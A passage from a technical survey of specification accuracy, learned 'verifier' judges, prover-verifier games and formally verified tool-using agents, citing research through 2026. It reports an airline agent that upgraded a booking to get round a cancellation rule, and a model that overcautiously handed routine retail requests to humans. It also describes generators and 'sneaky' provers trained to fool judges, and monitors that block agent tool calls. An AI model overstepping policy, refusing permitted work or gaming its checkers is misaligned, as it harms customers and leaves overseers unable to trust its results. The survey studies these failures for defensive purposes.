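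Industrial requirements are harder to translate because they nest conditions and often leave the timing implicit. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. The model identified 98.5% of the basic propositions but got only 49 of the formulas right. One of its formulas required a navigation system to set its output immediately on entering a mode, while the reference formula required it to do so only eventually.

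Ma and colleagues then developed Req2LTL, in which the model only breaks each requirement down into a tree of scopes, relations and propositions, and fixed rules turn the tree into LTL. All the resulting formulas for the aerospace requirements were syntactically valid, and 88.4% were semantically correct.

Such scores depend on the reference formulas, which can be debatable. One requirement is that a system shall use a weighted average of the angles from two modules unless it switches to a single module or regains its GPS signal. In GPT-4o's translation, the average applies whenever the system uses both modules and neither exception holds. Ma and colleagues count this as wrong, partly because it lacks an "until". But if the system keeps using both modules until an exception occurs, GPT-4o's formula is equivalent to one with W. The reference formula uses U, so a system that ran on both modules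 forever would violate it, although the requirement seems to allow this.

### How accurate are translations into PDDL?

Dantas and colleagues report that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL were semantically correct on a benchmark from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4o got 24.8% right without any worked examples, and Google's open-weight Gemma 2 27B got 34.2% right after Zuo and colleagues trained it on the task. The models received the domain file and only had to write the problem file. The tasks came from three standard planning puzzles about stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms and painting floor tiles.

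A program compared each problem file with the reference by turning both into graphs of objects and facts, filling in goal facts that had to be true anyway, and checking whether the graphs had the same structure. Harmless differences in naming or order therefore didn't count as errors. Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% were parseable and 94.4% described a task that some plan could solve, so solvability is weak evidence that a file describes the right task. But many of the failures came from declaring object types, which two of the three domains don't use. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored these declarations, so many of the "wrong" files may have described the right task.

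Newer models do far better on this benchmark. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested a sample of 60 Planetarium problems and let each model revise its answer up to twice after feedback from a parser, a planner and a language-model critic. GPT-5.5 got 93.2% right and Claude Opus 4.7 got 100%, compared with 26.7% for the older and smaller GPT-4.1-mini. The feedback accounts for little of the improvement, since Opus 4.7 got 96.7% right on its first attempt.

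The same models had more trouble with PDDL 2.1, which adds durations and numerical quantities. The checks accepted at least 93% of their files, but at most 25% exactly matched the reference after renaming. A file can fail this comparison and still describe the task correctly, so the true accuracy is unclear. All these tests supplied the domain file. *PDDLCoder* (2026) introduces a harder benchmark in which the model itself must work out each action's preconditions and effects.

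Requirements written by people who don't know PDDL are less orderly than those generated from a benchmark template. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, collected 90 goals from employees of their company, Filuta AI, most of them written by people with no PDDL experience. Six models from 2025 each handled 92% to 96% of the goals correctly. The given domain could not express 45 of the goals, and the correct response was to say so, but each model wrote a formula for two to four of them. Such mistakes are easy to miss because a planner may solve the resulting task even though nobody asked for it.

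### The CLEVER audit

The reference specifications in a benchmark can also be wrong. CLEVER (2025) contains 161 short programming problems, each with an English description and a human-written reference specification in Lean. A model has to write its own specification from the description and prove it equivalent to the reference. It also has to write a program and prove that it meets the reference.

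In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three agent systems on the whole benchmark: Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-5.4, and OpenHands with the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. Agents could report that a proof was impossible but were asked to support the claim with an argument or a counterexample.

In its runs, Claude found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of CLEVER's 161 entries and a faulty helper definition in one more. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all of these verdicts. In separate runs, at least one of GPT-5.4 and Kimi also flagged 77 of these 81 entries. Four entries were infeasible because of parts that the agents could not change. One of these essentially required proving the Collatz conjecture.

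| Error in the reference specification | Entries |
|---|---|
| "And" where "if … then" was meant | 15 |
| Missing parentheses, so Lean groups the formula differently | 12 |
| A demand that covers impossible inputs, such as a list of negative length | 7 |
| Natural-number arithmetic, in which 3 − 5 is 0 | 4 |
| A default value for positions outside a list | 4 |
| Other errors of encoding, such as an "or" that is always true | 8 |
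| The wrong meaning, such as a different formula or operation | 21 |
| A missing requirement | 8 |
| A missing edge case, such as an empty list | 4 |
| An extra requirement | 2 |

Five of the 80 wrong references have two kinds of error, so the counts add up to 85. In 48 of the 80, the error was at least partly in how the writer encoded the requirement in Lean. Someone who knew exactly what the program should do could still have made these mistakes. Claude's own specifications rarely contained encoding errors but sometimes left out a requirement.

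Equivalence to a reference obviously cannot show correctness if the reference is wrong. In three cases, a specification by GPT-5.4 or Kimi passed because it repeated the reference's error. The form of the theorem causes another problem. CLEVER asks for a proof that, for every program f,

(P(f, x) for every input x) if and only if (Q(f, x) for every input x)

where P is the new specification and Q is the reference. If no program can satisfy either of them, both sides are false for every f, and the theorem is true no matter what else P and Q say. Claude proved two such empty equivalences.

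A specification that fails the equivalence test may also be valid. In 13 entries the reference was sound, but the description allowed other readings and none of Claude's specifications matched the reference. Descriptions are often ambiguous. One, for example, asks for dates in the format mm-dd-yyyy without saying whether a single-digit month is acceptable. Over all its runs, Claude wrote specifications that Claude itself judged valid for 159 of the 161 entries, but only 67 entries had one that passed the equivalence test. The 159 figure is less certain than the count of wrong references, because the CLEVER team did not review Claude's specifications.

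Trying to prove a program correct didn't reliably expose a flawed reference specification either. Claude completed such proofs for 34 of the 81 flawed entries, more often when the error weakened the specification.

### Scoring the whole artifact

Miranda, Daruru and colleagues (2026), in *VeriBench*, grade a complete Lean file instead of separate steps. An agent receives a Python program and must produce a Lean version with tests, theorems and proofs. The score is the geometric mean of five factors:

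(f1 · f2 · f3 · f4 · f5)^(1/5)

The five factors measure whether the file compiles, its proofs are complete, and its theorems match those in a reference file, and whether the reference passes its own tests and has complete proofs. If four factors are 1 and the other is 0.1, the score is 0.63, while an ordinary average would be 0.82. If any factor is 0, the score is 0, because one broken part can make the file useless as a guarantee.

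On the three factors that concern the agent's own work, Codex with GPT-5.4 scored 0.29 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.22. All their files compiled, but they scored at most 0.105 for matching the reference theorems, as judged by a language model. Miranda and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 between five human raters and a different automated judge, so that result doesn't validate the judge used for these scores.

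The CLEVER audit gives another reason for caution, because an agent's theorems may be reasonable even when they differ from the reference. Checking that a reference's proofs are complete would catch a reference that no program can satisfy, but not one that is too weak.

### Ways to check a specification

**Asking the user to choose.** An agent that logs in, logs out and then reads a record satisfies even the good translation of the login rule. A tool could ask the user whether that is acceptable. Asking can resolve an ambiguity that somebody has noticed, but the user can't pick a reading that the tool doesn't offer. In the CLEVER audit, Claude listed up to four readings for each entry where an earlier attempt had not matched the reference. The list included a match for only nine of the 24 such entries with sound references. Dantas and colleagues also report that nl2spec's translations of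 new or ambiguous requirements still contained errors despite its interactive corrections.

**Testing on known cases.** Engineers can run a formula on sequences whose correct verdict they already know:

| Sequence | Obeys the rule? | (not read) W login | F read → F login | (not read_all) W login | (not read) U login |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| login, read | yes | true | true | true | true |
| search | yes | true | true | true | false |
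| read, login | no | false | true | true | false |
| read | no | false | false | true | false |

Bad cases expose the weak and vacuous formulas, but the formula with U fails only on a good case, so a test set needs both kinds. The cases must also be well chosen, since none of these four sequences covers the question about logging out. Sosso and colleagues report that an earlier study, which generated tests automatically, flagged 18 CLEVER entries as defective, far fewer than the agents found.

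A model can translate a formula back into plain language so that a person can compare it with the original sentence. Newcomb and Ochoa asked models to explain how each part of a formula corresponds to the requirement. However, a model that writes both the formula and the explanation may explain what it meant to write instead of what it wrote. Newcomb and Ochoa also discuss ltl2timeline, a program that draws a formula as a timeline, which avoids this risk because it works from the formula alone. Neither method helps if the original sentence left something out.

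A second model can make the comparison instead of a person, but the results have been mixed. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of their critic's verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. The critic had accepted 12 files, three of which did not describe the task faithfully. The agents in the CLEVER audit were far more reliable, perhaps because they were newer, could use Lean and had to argue for their verdicts.

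**Comparing independent translations.** If several translations of a sentence give different formulas, either the sentence is ambiguous or at least one formula is wrong. Newcomb and Ochoa ran each of six models five times on 15 requirements and measured the share of formula pairs that agreed. If only four of the five formulas agree, six of the ten pairs match, so the score is 0.6. For LTL, software can also find a sequence on which two formulas differ, such as "read, login", which distinguishes the good translation from the weak one. A user can judge that sequence without knowing logic. But agreement is weak evidence of correctness, because models can make the same mistake, as the repeated errors in CLEVER show.

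**Proving sanity lemmas.** A user can ask for proofs that some behavior satisfies the specification and that some possible behavior violates it. The Lean version with "and" fails the first check if the behavior has to include a read, and the formula with read_all fails the second. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from FaithformBench, a 2026 benchmark, in which the model Kimina had to formalize the deliberately false step "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51" (the correct value is 45). Kimina declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies the condition 3^x = 5, so the false statement became provable. Asking for a proof that some x meets the condition would have revealed the problem.

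Sosso and colleagues suggest proving that at least one program satisfies each program specification, which would have ruled out the empty equivalences. Such lemmas cannot catch every weak specification. For example, the formula F read → F login passes both checks because some sequences satisfy it and others don't.

### Is specification now the bottleneck?

Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification services, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications and models. They cite a study in which 89.5% of an agent's formal statements of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Dantas and colleagues also call specification the bottleneck, but the PDDL figures they emphasize are from 2024, and newer models score far higher. Miranda and colleagues consider formulating theorems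 at least as serious an obstacle as proving them, though their evidence relies on comparing outputs with a reference.

By contrast, models did better at specifications than at proofs on the 2025 benchmark *VERINA*. The best model, OpenAI's o3, wrote sound and complete specifications for 52.3% of the tasks but completed only 4.9% of the proofs. Models have become much better at proofs since then. In the CLEVER audit, Claude wrote a specification it judged valid, and proved a program correct against it, for 151 of the 157 feasible entries. For short functions with a clear description, neither writing the specification nor proving the program correct is much of an obstacle.

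Specifying a larger system involves decisions that translation alone can't settle. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at the same time. Before anyone can verify it, somebody has to decide whether the goal is memory safety, first-in-first-out order or something else, whether memory can run out, and which operations can be interrupted. A model can identify these choices and write the answers in Lean, but if the requirement doesn't contain the answers, the model has to get them from a person or guess.

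## Learned judges that give a verdict without a proof

Many outputs never get a formal specification. Nobody has a formula for a good explanation, and mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary prose, which Lean's kernel can't check. Researchers often use a learned judge to score such outputs, whether they are answers, proofs or an agent's plans. Machine-learning papers usually call the judge a "verifier", but it isn't sound, and only its record on test cases supports its verdicts. (The "learned verifier" of Dvijotham and colleagues is an exception, because its predictions always give valid bounds.)

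### Scoring answers and steps

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) built an early judge for a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems. They first trained a language model, the generator, to write solutions. It wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and they labeled a solution correct if its final answer was right. Then they trained a second model, the judge, to predict these labels. For a new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one the judge scored highest. This helped about as much as making the generator 30 times larger.

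Outcome supervision labels a solution by its final answer alone, so it rewards bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. For example, a student who "cancels" the sixes in 16/64 gets 1/4, which is correct. Process supervision labels each step, so it would mark the canceling as an error. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) reports that Lightman and coworkers got better results with process supervision on a set of harder problems, but people had to label the steps, which is expensive.

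Cobbe and colleagues trained a judge to give a score after every token (a word or part of one), predicting each time whether the solution would end with the right answer. It eventually did better than a judge that scored only the finished solution. But the labels still came from the final answer, so they didn't directly indicate which step was wrong.

With the smaller of two generators, results improved as the number of candidate solutions per problem rose to 400, then got worse. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a longer search is more likely to find wrong solutions that fool the judge.

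### How selection magnifies a small error rate

Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers and its errors are independent. The probability that it accepts at least one of 100 bad answers is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 1,000 bad answers, the probability is above 99.99%. But real errors are rarely independent. If all 100 attempts contain the same mistake, the judge may accept or reject them all, and the probability could be much closer to 1%.

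A judge's false acceptances matter most on hard problems, where right answers are rare. Suppose the generator solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and the judge accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, the judge accepts the 100 right answers and 999 of the 99,900 wrong ones. About ten in eleven accepted answers are then wrong, even though the judge gave the correct verdict on 99% of the attempts. A sound checker accepts no wrong answers, however many attempts the generator makes.

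Training the generator against the judge makes the problem worse. Selection only picks among answers the generator would have written anyway, whereas reinforcement learning makes it write more answers like those the judge accepted. In the example, ten in eleven rewards go to wrong answers, so the generator learns whatever helped those answers pass. The 1% error rate was for the generator's answers before this training and no longer applies.

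Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, produced this effect on purpose with models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. They rewarded a generator only for the judge's score on grade-school math problems, and kept training until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct. Then they added its solutions to the judge's training data and repeated the process. The generator's accuracy generally took longer to collapse in later rounds, and some judges eventually withstood 8,000 training steps, though this shows only that one kind of attack failed within that limit.

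### A judge for written proofs

The Chinese company DeepSeek used a judge to train a model that writes whole proofs in prose. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how mathematicians first scored a sample of model-written proofs. A score of 1 meant complete and rigorous, 0.5 meant minor errors or gaps, and 0 meant a fatal flaw. If the mathematicians' score was s and the judge's was s′, the judge's reward was

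1 − |s′ − s|

The judge could still earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing errors. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second judge to check whether the reported errors were real and justified the score. Using its ratings in training raised the average quality of the first judge's reports, as measured by the second judge, from 0.85 to 0.96, but did not make the first judge's scores more accurate.

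The generator also had to assess its own proof. Its reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. A fatally flawed proof earned nothing if the generator called it perfect, but up to 0.24 if the generator admitted the flaw. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earned 1. This encourages honesty only about flaws that the judge can find, because the generator earned the full reward for calling a flawed proof perfect if the proof fooled the judge.

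As the generator improved, the judge needed new training examples, and in the last two rounds models supplied all the labels. The judge examined each new proof many times, and the second judge reviewed any errors it reported. If the second judge confirmed no errors, the proof got the label "correct". Shao and colleagues found that these labels agreed well with experts' views. Still, if every examination missed a flaw, the flawed proof would enter the training data labeled "correct".

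For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and examined each one 64 times. It then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed all 64 examinations. The same model does all the examinations, so if it can't recognize a certain kind of flaw, it will miss that flaw all 64 times. If each examination instead had an independent 50% chance of missing a flaw, all 64 would miss it only about once in 18 quintillion cases.

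Human experts graded the best proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. In these two contests and a Chinese one, it fully solved 20 problems, and those proofs had passed all 64 examinations. This is good evidence that the judge works on contest problems, but the sample is small. If 10% of passing proofs were wrong, a sample of 20 would still contain no wrong ones about 12% of the time.

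Shao and colleagues also report that their model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems. That comparison is weaker evidence because their own judge did the grading, and only their model had trained against that judge. They measured the judge's soundness but did not prove it, and each verdict applies to a single proof.

### Prover-verifier games

Some researchers have tried to recover a guarantee by borrowing from the theory of interactive proofs, which dates from 1985. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power exchanges messages with a powerful but untrusted prover. An honest prover can convince the verifier of true claims, but no prover can convince it of a false one except with a small probability, a property called soundness.

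Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, replaced both the prover and the judge with neural networks. They trained the judge to answer a yes-or-no question correctly and the prover to get a "yes" from the judge, whatever the true answer. The prover therefore helps the judge when the true answer is "yes" and tries to mislead it when the true answer is "no". Anil and colleagues hoped the judge would learn to rely only on messages it could check.

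Whether the game rewards such a judge depends on the order of play. Anil and colleagues compared eight orders, which differ in when each side chooses its strategy and when the question becomes known:

- If the judge knows the question before it chooses a strategy, its best strategy is simply to give the right answer to that question, and it learns nothing about checking.
- If the prover chooses first, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information.
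- If both choose at once, before they know the question, they can get stuck with a judge that ignores the prover.
- If the judge chooses first, before it knows the question, the game has the desired solution.

In the last case, the judge picks the rule that does best against the prover's best response to it. Game theorists call the result a Stackelberg equilibrium. A judge that a prover can fool is not at such an equilibrium, because it would do better by switching to a sound rule. This argument assumes that a sound rule exists and that the judge's network can represent it, but does not show that training will find it.

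One experiment used small images that each contained a plus sign in one of two colors. The judge had to identify the color but could look at only part of the image, so it used a message from the prover to choose where to look. After training, Anil and colleagues froze the judge and continued to train the prover against it. The judge still rejected every false claim, and it rejected 99% when they optimized the messages directly. A judge trained with an always helpful prover rejected no false claims in either test. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that the first judge might still accept false proofs that are hard to find.

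Kirchner and colleagues scaled the game up to language models that write solutions to grade-school problems. The main judge used about a thousandth as much computation in its initial training as the prover. Each round had three steps:

1. They trained the judge to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They trained one prover in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that the judge found convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it earned them for convincing incorrect ones.
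3. When the sneaky solutions scored as high as the helpful ones, they added the new solutions to the judge's training data and started again from the original models.

An answer key determined which solutions were correct, so this was still outcome supervision. Because training requires such a key, the method doesn't directly apply to problems whose answers nobody knows.

The judges became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues attacked them with separately trained sneaky provers, using three reward rules. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a judge with a hundredth of the prover's computation. Two of the attacks still worked against the judge with a thousandth of the prover's computation until round 4. A judge as large as the prover did not become more robust in later rounds, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes more easily.

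The training also affected how well people could check the solutions. Kirchner and colleagues gave contractors 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. When they trained a model only to get right answers, its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable, and the contractors became slower and less accurate. By the end of the game, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions as well as they had judged the original model's. The helpful prover solved more problems than the original model but fewer than the model trained only for right answers. The contractors got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds, though this result is from a pilot study with design flaws.

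Kirchner and colleagues prove that a judge is sound at equilibrium if the prover can be any function from problems to solutions. They point out that real language models don't meet this condition, and that training may not reach an equilibrium. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that their trained judges are sound, though their measurements support it. The judges also assess one solution at a time, so accepting a solution doesn't show that the prover is reliable on other problems.

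### Letting the judge ask questions

In these games, the prover sends one message and the judge decides. Interactive proofs can establish more kinds of claims because the verifier can ask unpredictable questions. In a classic example, a prover claims that two graphs, which are networks of points and lines, have different structures. The verifier secretly picks one, shuffles its points and asks the prover which graph it picked. A powerful prover can always tell if the structures differ, but can only guess if they are the same, so a false claim survives 20 rounds with a probability of about one in a million. Unlike 64 examinations by the same learned judge, these rounds are independent because the verifier makes a new random choice each time.

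*Neural Interactive Proofs*, by Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day, extends prover-verifier games to such exchanges. It also shows that the earlier equilibrium result can fail without restrictions on the players' strategies. In the new game, the judge still commits to its strategy first, but both players' goals depend on the worst error over all inputs instead of the average error. If a sound protocol exists for the problem, the players' strategies form one exactly when they are approximately at a Stackelberg equilibrium.

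This moves the difficulty into training. A learner sees a limited number of examples and usually reduces its average error, so a prover may still be able to fool it on rare inputs. Hammond and Adam-Day give conditions under which a low average error also ensures a low worst-case error, but many problems don't meet them. They also describe training methods better suited to finding the right equilibrium, but did not use those methods in their experiments.

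In the larger experiment, GPT-4o acted as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The two models exchanged messages about whether a Python program matched an English description. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug that a model had inserted, typically by changing about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, the best protocols improved accuracy by around 11% over a judge trained alone.

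Part of this advantage came from a flaw in the training procedure. The judge trained alone rejected too many programs, and the procedure made this worse by training the judge only on cases it had already judged correctly. Correcting the procedure raised this judge's accuracy considerably but barely changed the average accuracy of the interactive protocols. It also reduced the share of programs that each protocol got wrong in all ten trials, a measure closer to the worst-case error the theory concerns.

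The soundness proof applies to an equilibrium that nobody has shown these models reached. Hammond and Adam-Day instead measured accuracy on individual programs. They warn that the method in its current form does not guarantee safety. They also note that it trains a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, a skill that could be used to manipulate people.

### Models that prove each answer to a fixed checker

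Amit and colleagues kept the interactive proof but removed the learned judge. A person writes the checking algorithm and proves it sound, and only the prover learns. They call the result a self-proving model. It gives an answer y to a question x, then tries to convince the checker that y is correct. Soundness means that for every question, every wrong answer and every possible prover,

probability that the checker accepts ≤ s

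where s is a small number called the soundness error.

Their experiment used the greatest common divisor (gcd), the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. Suppose a model answers that gcd(21, 15) = 3. As its proof, it supplies the numbers −2 and 3, and the checker confirms that

−2·21 + 3·15 = 3

and that 3 divides both 21 and 15. Any number that divides both 21 and 15 must also divide the left-hand side, and therefore 3. So no common divisor can be larger than 3, and 3 is one. If the model answered 5, the checker would reject it because 5 doesn't divide 21. If it answered 1, no proof could work, because adding multiples of 21 and 15 always gives a multiple of 3. The soundness error is therefore zero.

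The standard way to find the two numbers is Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly divides and keeps the remainder. Dividing 21 by 15 leaves 6, and dividing 15 by 6 leaves 3, which divides 6 exactly. Working backwards gives 3 = 15 − 2·6 = 15 − 2·(21 − 15) = −2·21 + 3·15, so the two numbers are −2 and 3. The checker needs only two multiplications, one addition and two divisions, and doesn't have to repeat the search.

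Amit and colleagues trained small language models, with 6.3 million parameters, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. They tested three ways of teaching the models to write proofs:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not tested |
| Answers and accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, accepted proofs and steps of Euclid's algorithm | 98.6% | 96.0% |

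Reinforcement learning rewarded the model whenever the checker accepted its proof. This avoids the risk of training against a learned judge, because the checker never accepts a wrong answer. But a model that never succeeds gets no reward, so it first has to learn from examples. The reinforcement learning run took more than a month on one graphics processor, while training on examples that showed the steps of Euclid's algorithm took about 75 minutes per run. The models trained on these steps also proved answers for some pairs of numbers that needed more steps than any of their training examples, so they weren't just copying the steps.

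The 96% is an estimate for the model as a whole, based on 1,000 test pairs, and it could be lower for other kinds of numbers. The guarantee applies to each accepted answer, whatever the input. A user of the best model would reject about 4% of its answers, including roughly 2.6% that were correct but lacked a valid proof. The user could then ask again as often as necessary without the risk that comes from using a learned judge to select answers.

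Interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, but using one requires somebody to define correctness mathematically and design an efficient checker. Nobody knows how to do that for a claim such as "this picture shows a pedestrian". Amit and colleagues also had to train a separate model for each task, and they leave a general model that can satisfy many checkers to future work.

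The paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2025 under the title *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*. By then, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had become a common way to train large language models, in fields from medical reasoning to robotics. Amit and colleagues regard it as an implementation of their own reinforcement learning method, with an added term that keeps the model close to its starting point. But many of these systems differ in what they give the user. They compute the reward by comparing the model's final answer with an answer key, which exists only for the training problems, so a user with a new problem gets an answer without a proof.

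## Formal verification of language-model agents

An agent's actions are easier to check than a proof written in prose. To refund an order, for example, an agent calls a tool with an order number and an amount, and ordinary software can inspect that call before it takes effect. Nobody can prove that the language model behind the agent will always follow a rule, as Christodorescu and colleagues argue, so researchers verify other things instead:

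- A workflow is a graph of steps that a developer fixes in advance, with language models working inside some of the steps. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) explains that a program can extract this graph from the source code. A proof can then cover every route through the graph, but not what a model does within a step.
- A plan is the sequence of actions an agent proposes for one task, sometimes with branches. A verifier can reject a bad plan before the agent has done anything.
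- A monitor can check a single tool call just before it runs. This works even if the agent has no plan, but the monitor doesn't know what the agent will do next.
- The finished record of a run shows whether the agent obeyed the rules, though too late to prevent harm. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applies such checks to recorded attacks, and warns that some rules depend on parts of the record that an attacker can write.

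### Rules for runs that end

Temporal logic usually describes runs that go on forever, but an agent's run ends. Dantas and colleagues therefore define satisfaction over a finite trace, the sequence of actions and states that a plan produces. For a trace with positions 1 to n, G p ("always p") is true at position i if p is true at every position from i to n. The operators F and W from the login example are also evaluated only up to position n. A plan satisfies a rule if the formula is true at position 1. A monitor can therefore report a violation if something required "eventually" hasn't happened by the time the agent stops.

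Dantas and colleagues measure agents by their safe success rate:

(tasks completed correctly with every rule satisfied) / (all tasks)

A benchmark that checks only results can miss errors in how an agent reached them. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that a simulated customer asked to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded one to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then canceled both without checking whether any of the flights had already taken off. The benchmark gave it full marks because the database ended up in the expected state.

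### A refund agent, verified before it acts

Suppose a shop's agent may refund orders, but must authenticate the customer first and needs a manager's approval for more than 100 euros. Written over traces, the rule is that for every call refund(o, m), where o is the order and m the amount:

- an earlier call get_order(o) returned an owner c, and an earlier call authenticate(c) returned true;
- if m > 100, an earlier call approve(o, m) returned true.

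The formula (not refund) W authenticate would be too weak, because it doesn't compare the customers, orders and amounts in different calls.

Each tool also needs a contract, which consists of a precondition and a postcondition for its calls.

| Tool | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| get_order(o) | o is an order number | returns the owner and the price in euros, which is above 0 |
| authenticate(c) | c is a customer | returns true only if the person in the chat has proved to be c |
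| approve(o, m) | m > 100 | returns true only if a manager has approved a refund of m for o |
| refund(o, m) | m > 0 | pays the customer exactly m |

He and colleagues' system, Soteria, represents a plan as a guarded transition system. This is a graph in which each transition makes at most one tool call, and a condition called a guard determines whether the agent may take the transition. A plan for the refund could look like this:

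```
LOOKUP:  owner, price = get_order(o)    then LOGIN
LOGIN:   ok = authenticate(owner)       if ok then AMOUNT, else DENIED
AMOUNT:  if price <= 100 then PAY, else ASK
ASK:     yes = approve(o, price)        if yes then PAY, else DENIED
PAY:     refund(o, price)               then DONE
```

A language model writes the agent's plan. Before the agent calls any tool, Soteria translates the plan into conditions for Dafny, the verifier that checked the loop invariants in the earlier sum program.

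Dafny has to prove that every call meets its tool's precondition. For example, the refund tool requires an amount above 0, which the contract of get_order guarantees.

The plan must also always give the agent a next step. At AMOUNT it does, because the price is either at most 100 or above 100. If the model had written "below 100" and "above 100", Dafny would have rejected the plan, because an order of exactly 100 euros would match neither condition.

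To verify the rule itself, Soteria adds a log that exists only in the proof and holds the position, arguments and result of each relevant call. Dafny must prove that the log satisfies the rule wherever the plan can end. In the example, every path to PAY first successfully authenticates the order's owner. The price is then either at most 100, which needs no approval, or above 100 with an approval for the same order and amount. This proves the rule for every order and every price, whereas checking the record of a finished run would cover only that run.

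If a check fails, the model gets an error message identifying the problem and tries again, up to eight times in the main experiments. If no plan passes, Soteria uses the best partly verified one.

A language model still chooses each call, so the agent may also depart from a verified plan. During the run, a conventional program called SpecMonitor therefore checks every proposed call against the contracts, the rules and the calls made so far. If the agent tries to pay before authenticating the customer, SpecMonitor blocks the call, and the agent can consult the plan for the next permitted step.

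Language models write the plans and draft the contracts and rules. Dafny checks the plans and SpecMonitor checks the calls, but people have to check the contracts and rules by hand.

### When a contract is wrong

Suppose the real refund tool also pays back the shipping cost, which its contract leaves out. For an order priced at 95 euros plus 15 euros for shipping, the plan skips the approval and the customer receives 110 euros. Dafny's proof is still valid, but it applies only to a tool that matches the contract, and the real one doesn't.

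SpecMonitor would not prevent the payment either, because the proposed call is for 95 euros. Soteria compares each result with the postcondition and stops the run if they don't match, but this would catch the error only after the payment, and only if the tool returned the amount it had paid.

The rule could also be wrong. If it applies to each refund separately, an agent can refund 60 euros twice on the same order, paying out 120 euros without approval, and still pass every check.

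Soteria can also require that a value come from an earlier result, to stop agents from inventing amounts. For example, one of its airline rules requires a refund to be derived from the reservation. But Soteria tracks only which results went into a value, so twice the price would count as derived from the price. Catching that error would require a separate rule about the amount.

*MANTRA* (2026) describes a way to find some of these errors. A solver compares two formal descriptions of a task, a set of generated checks and a "world model", and looks for a trace that one permits and the other forbids. If one description limited the total refund per order and the other limited only each individual refund, two refunds of 60 euros would reveal the conflict. But the solver cannot find a mistake that both descriptions share, such as leaving out the shipping cost.

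### What the proofs added in Soteria's tests

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks. Of these, 164 were airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), some τ²-bench tasks require the agent to refuse the customer's request, and the others require it to make a correct change. The remaining 43 tasks, from the Toolathlon benchmark, involved files, documents and the command line. The researchers wrote 98 rules in total, which took a few hours per benchmark.

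With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, the safe success rates were:

| Method | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (114 tasks) | Toolathlon (43 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 52.0% | 46.5% | 11.6% |
| AgentSpec | 56.0% | 37.7% | 9.3% |
| Soteria | 88.0% | 90.4% | 18.6% |

AgentSpec is a monitor that checks single calls against rules and uses no plan.

Soteria had no violations with any of the four models tested, while every other method had some on every benchmark. Soteria's result is partly guaranteed by design, because SpecMonitor blocks calls that would break the same rules He and colleagues used to count violations. They also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool calls, counts violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, so mistakes in the rules the system enforces are more likely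 to be noticed.

The gain in safe success is more informative, but little of it came from the proofs. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini's safe success rate was 44% with an unverified plan and 46% once Dafny checked the plans. Reusable sub-plans for standard procedures raised it to 50%, and adding SpecMonitor raised it to 60%. For Gemini 3 Flash, the corresponding rates were 32%, 32%, 38% and 62%.

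Claude Opus 4.6 improved so much on the retail tasks largely because it had been too cautious. Without a plan, it often looked up everything it needed and then transferred the customer to a human. It made the required kind of change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, compared with all of them under Soteria.

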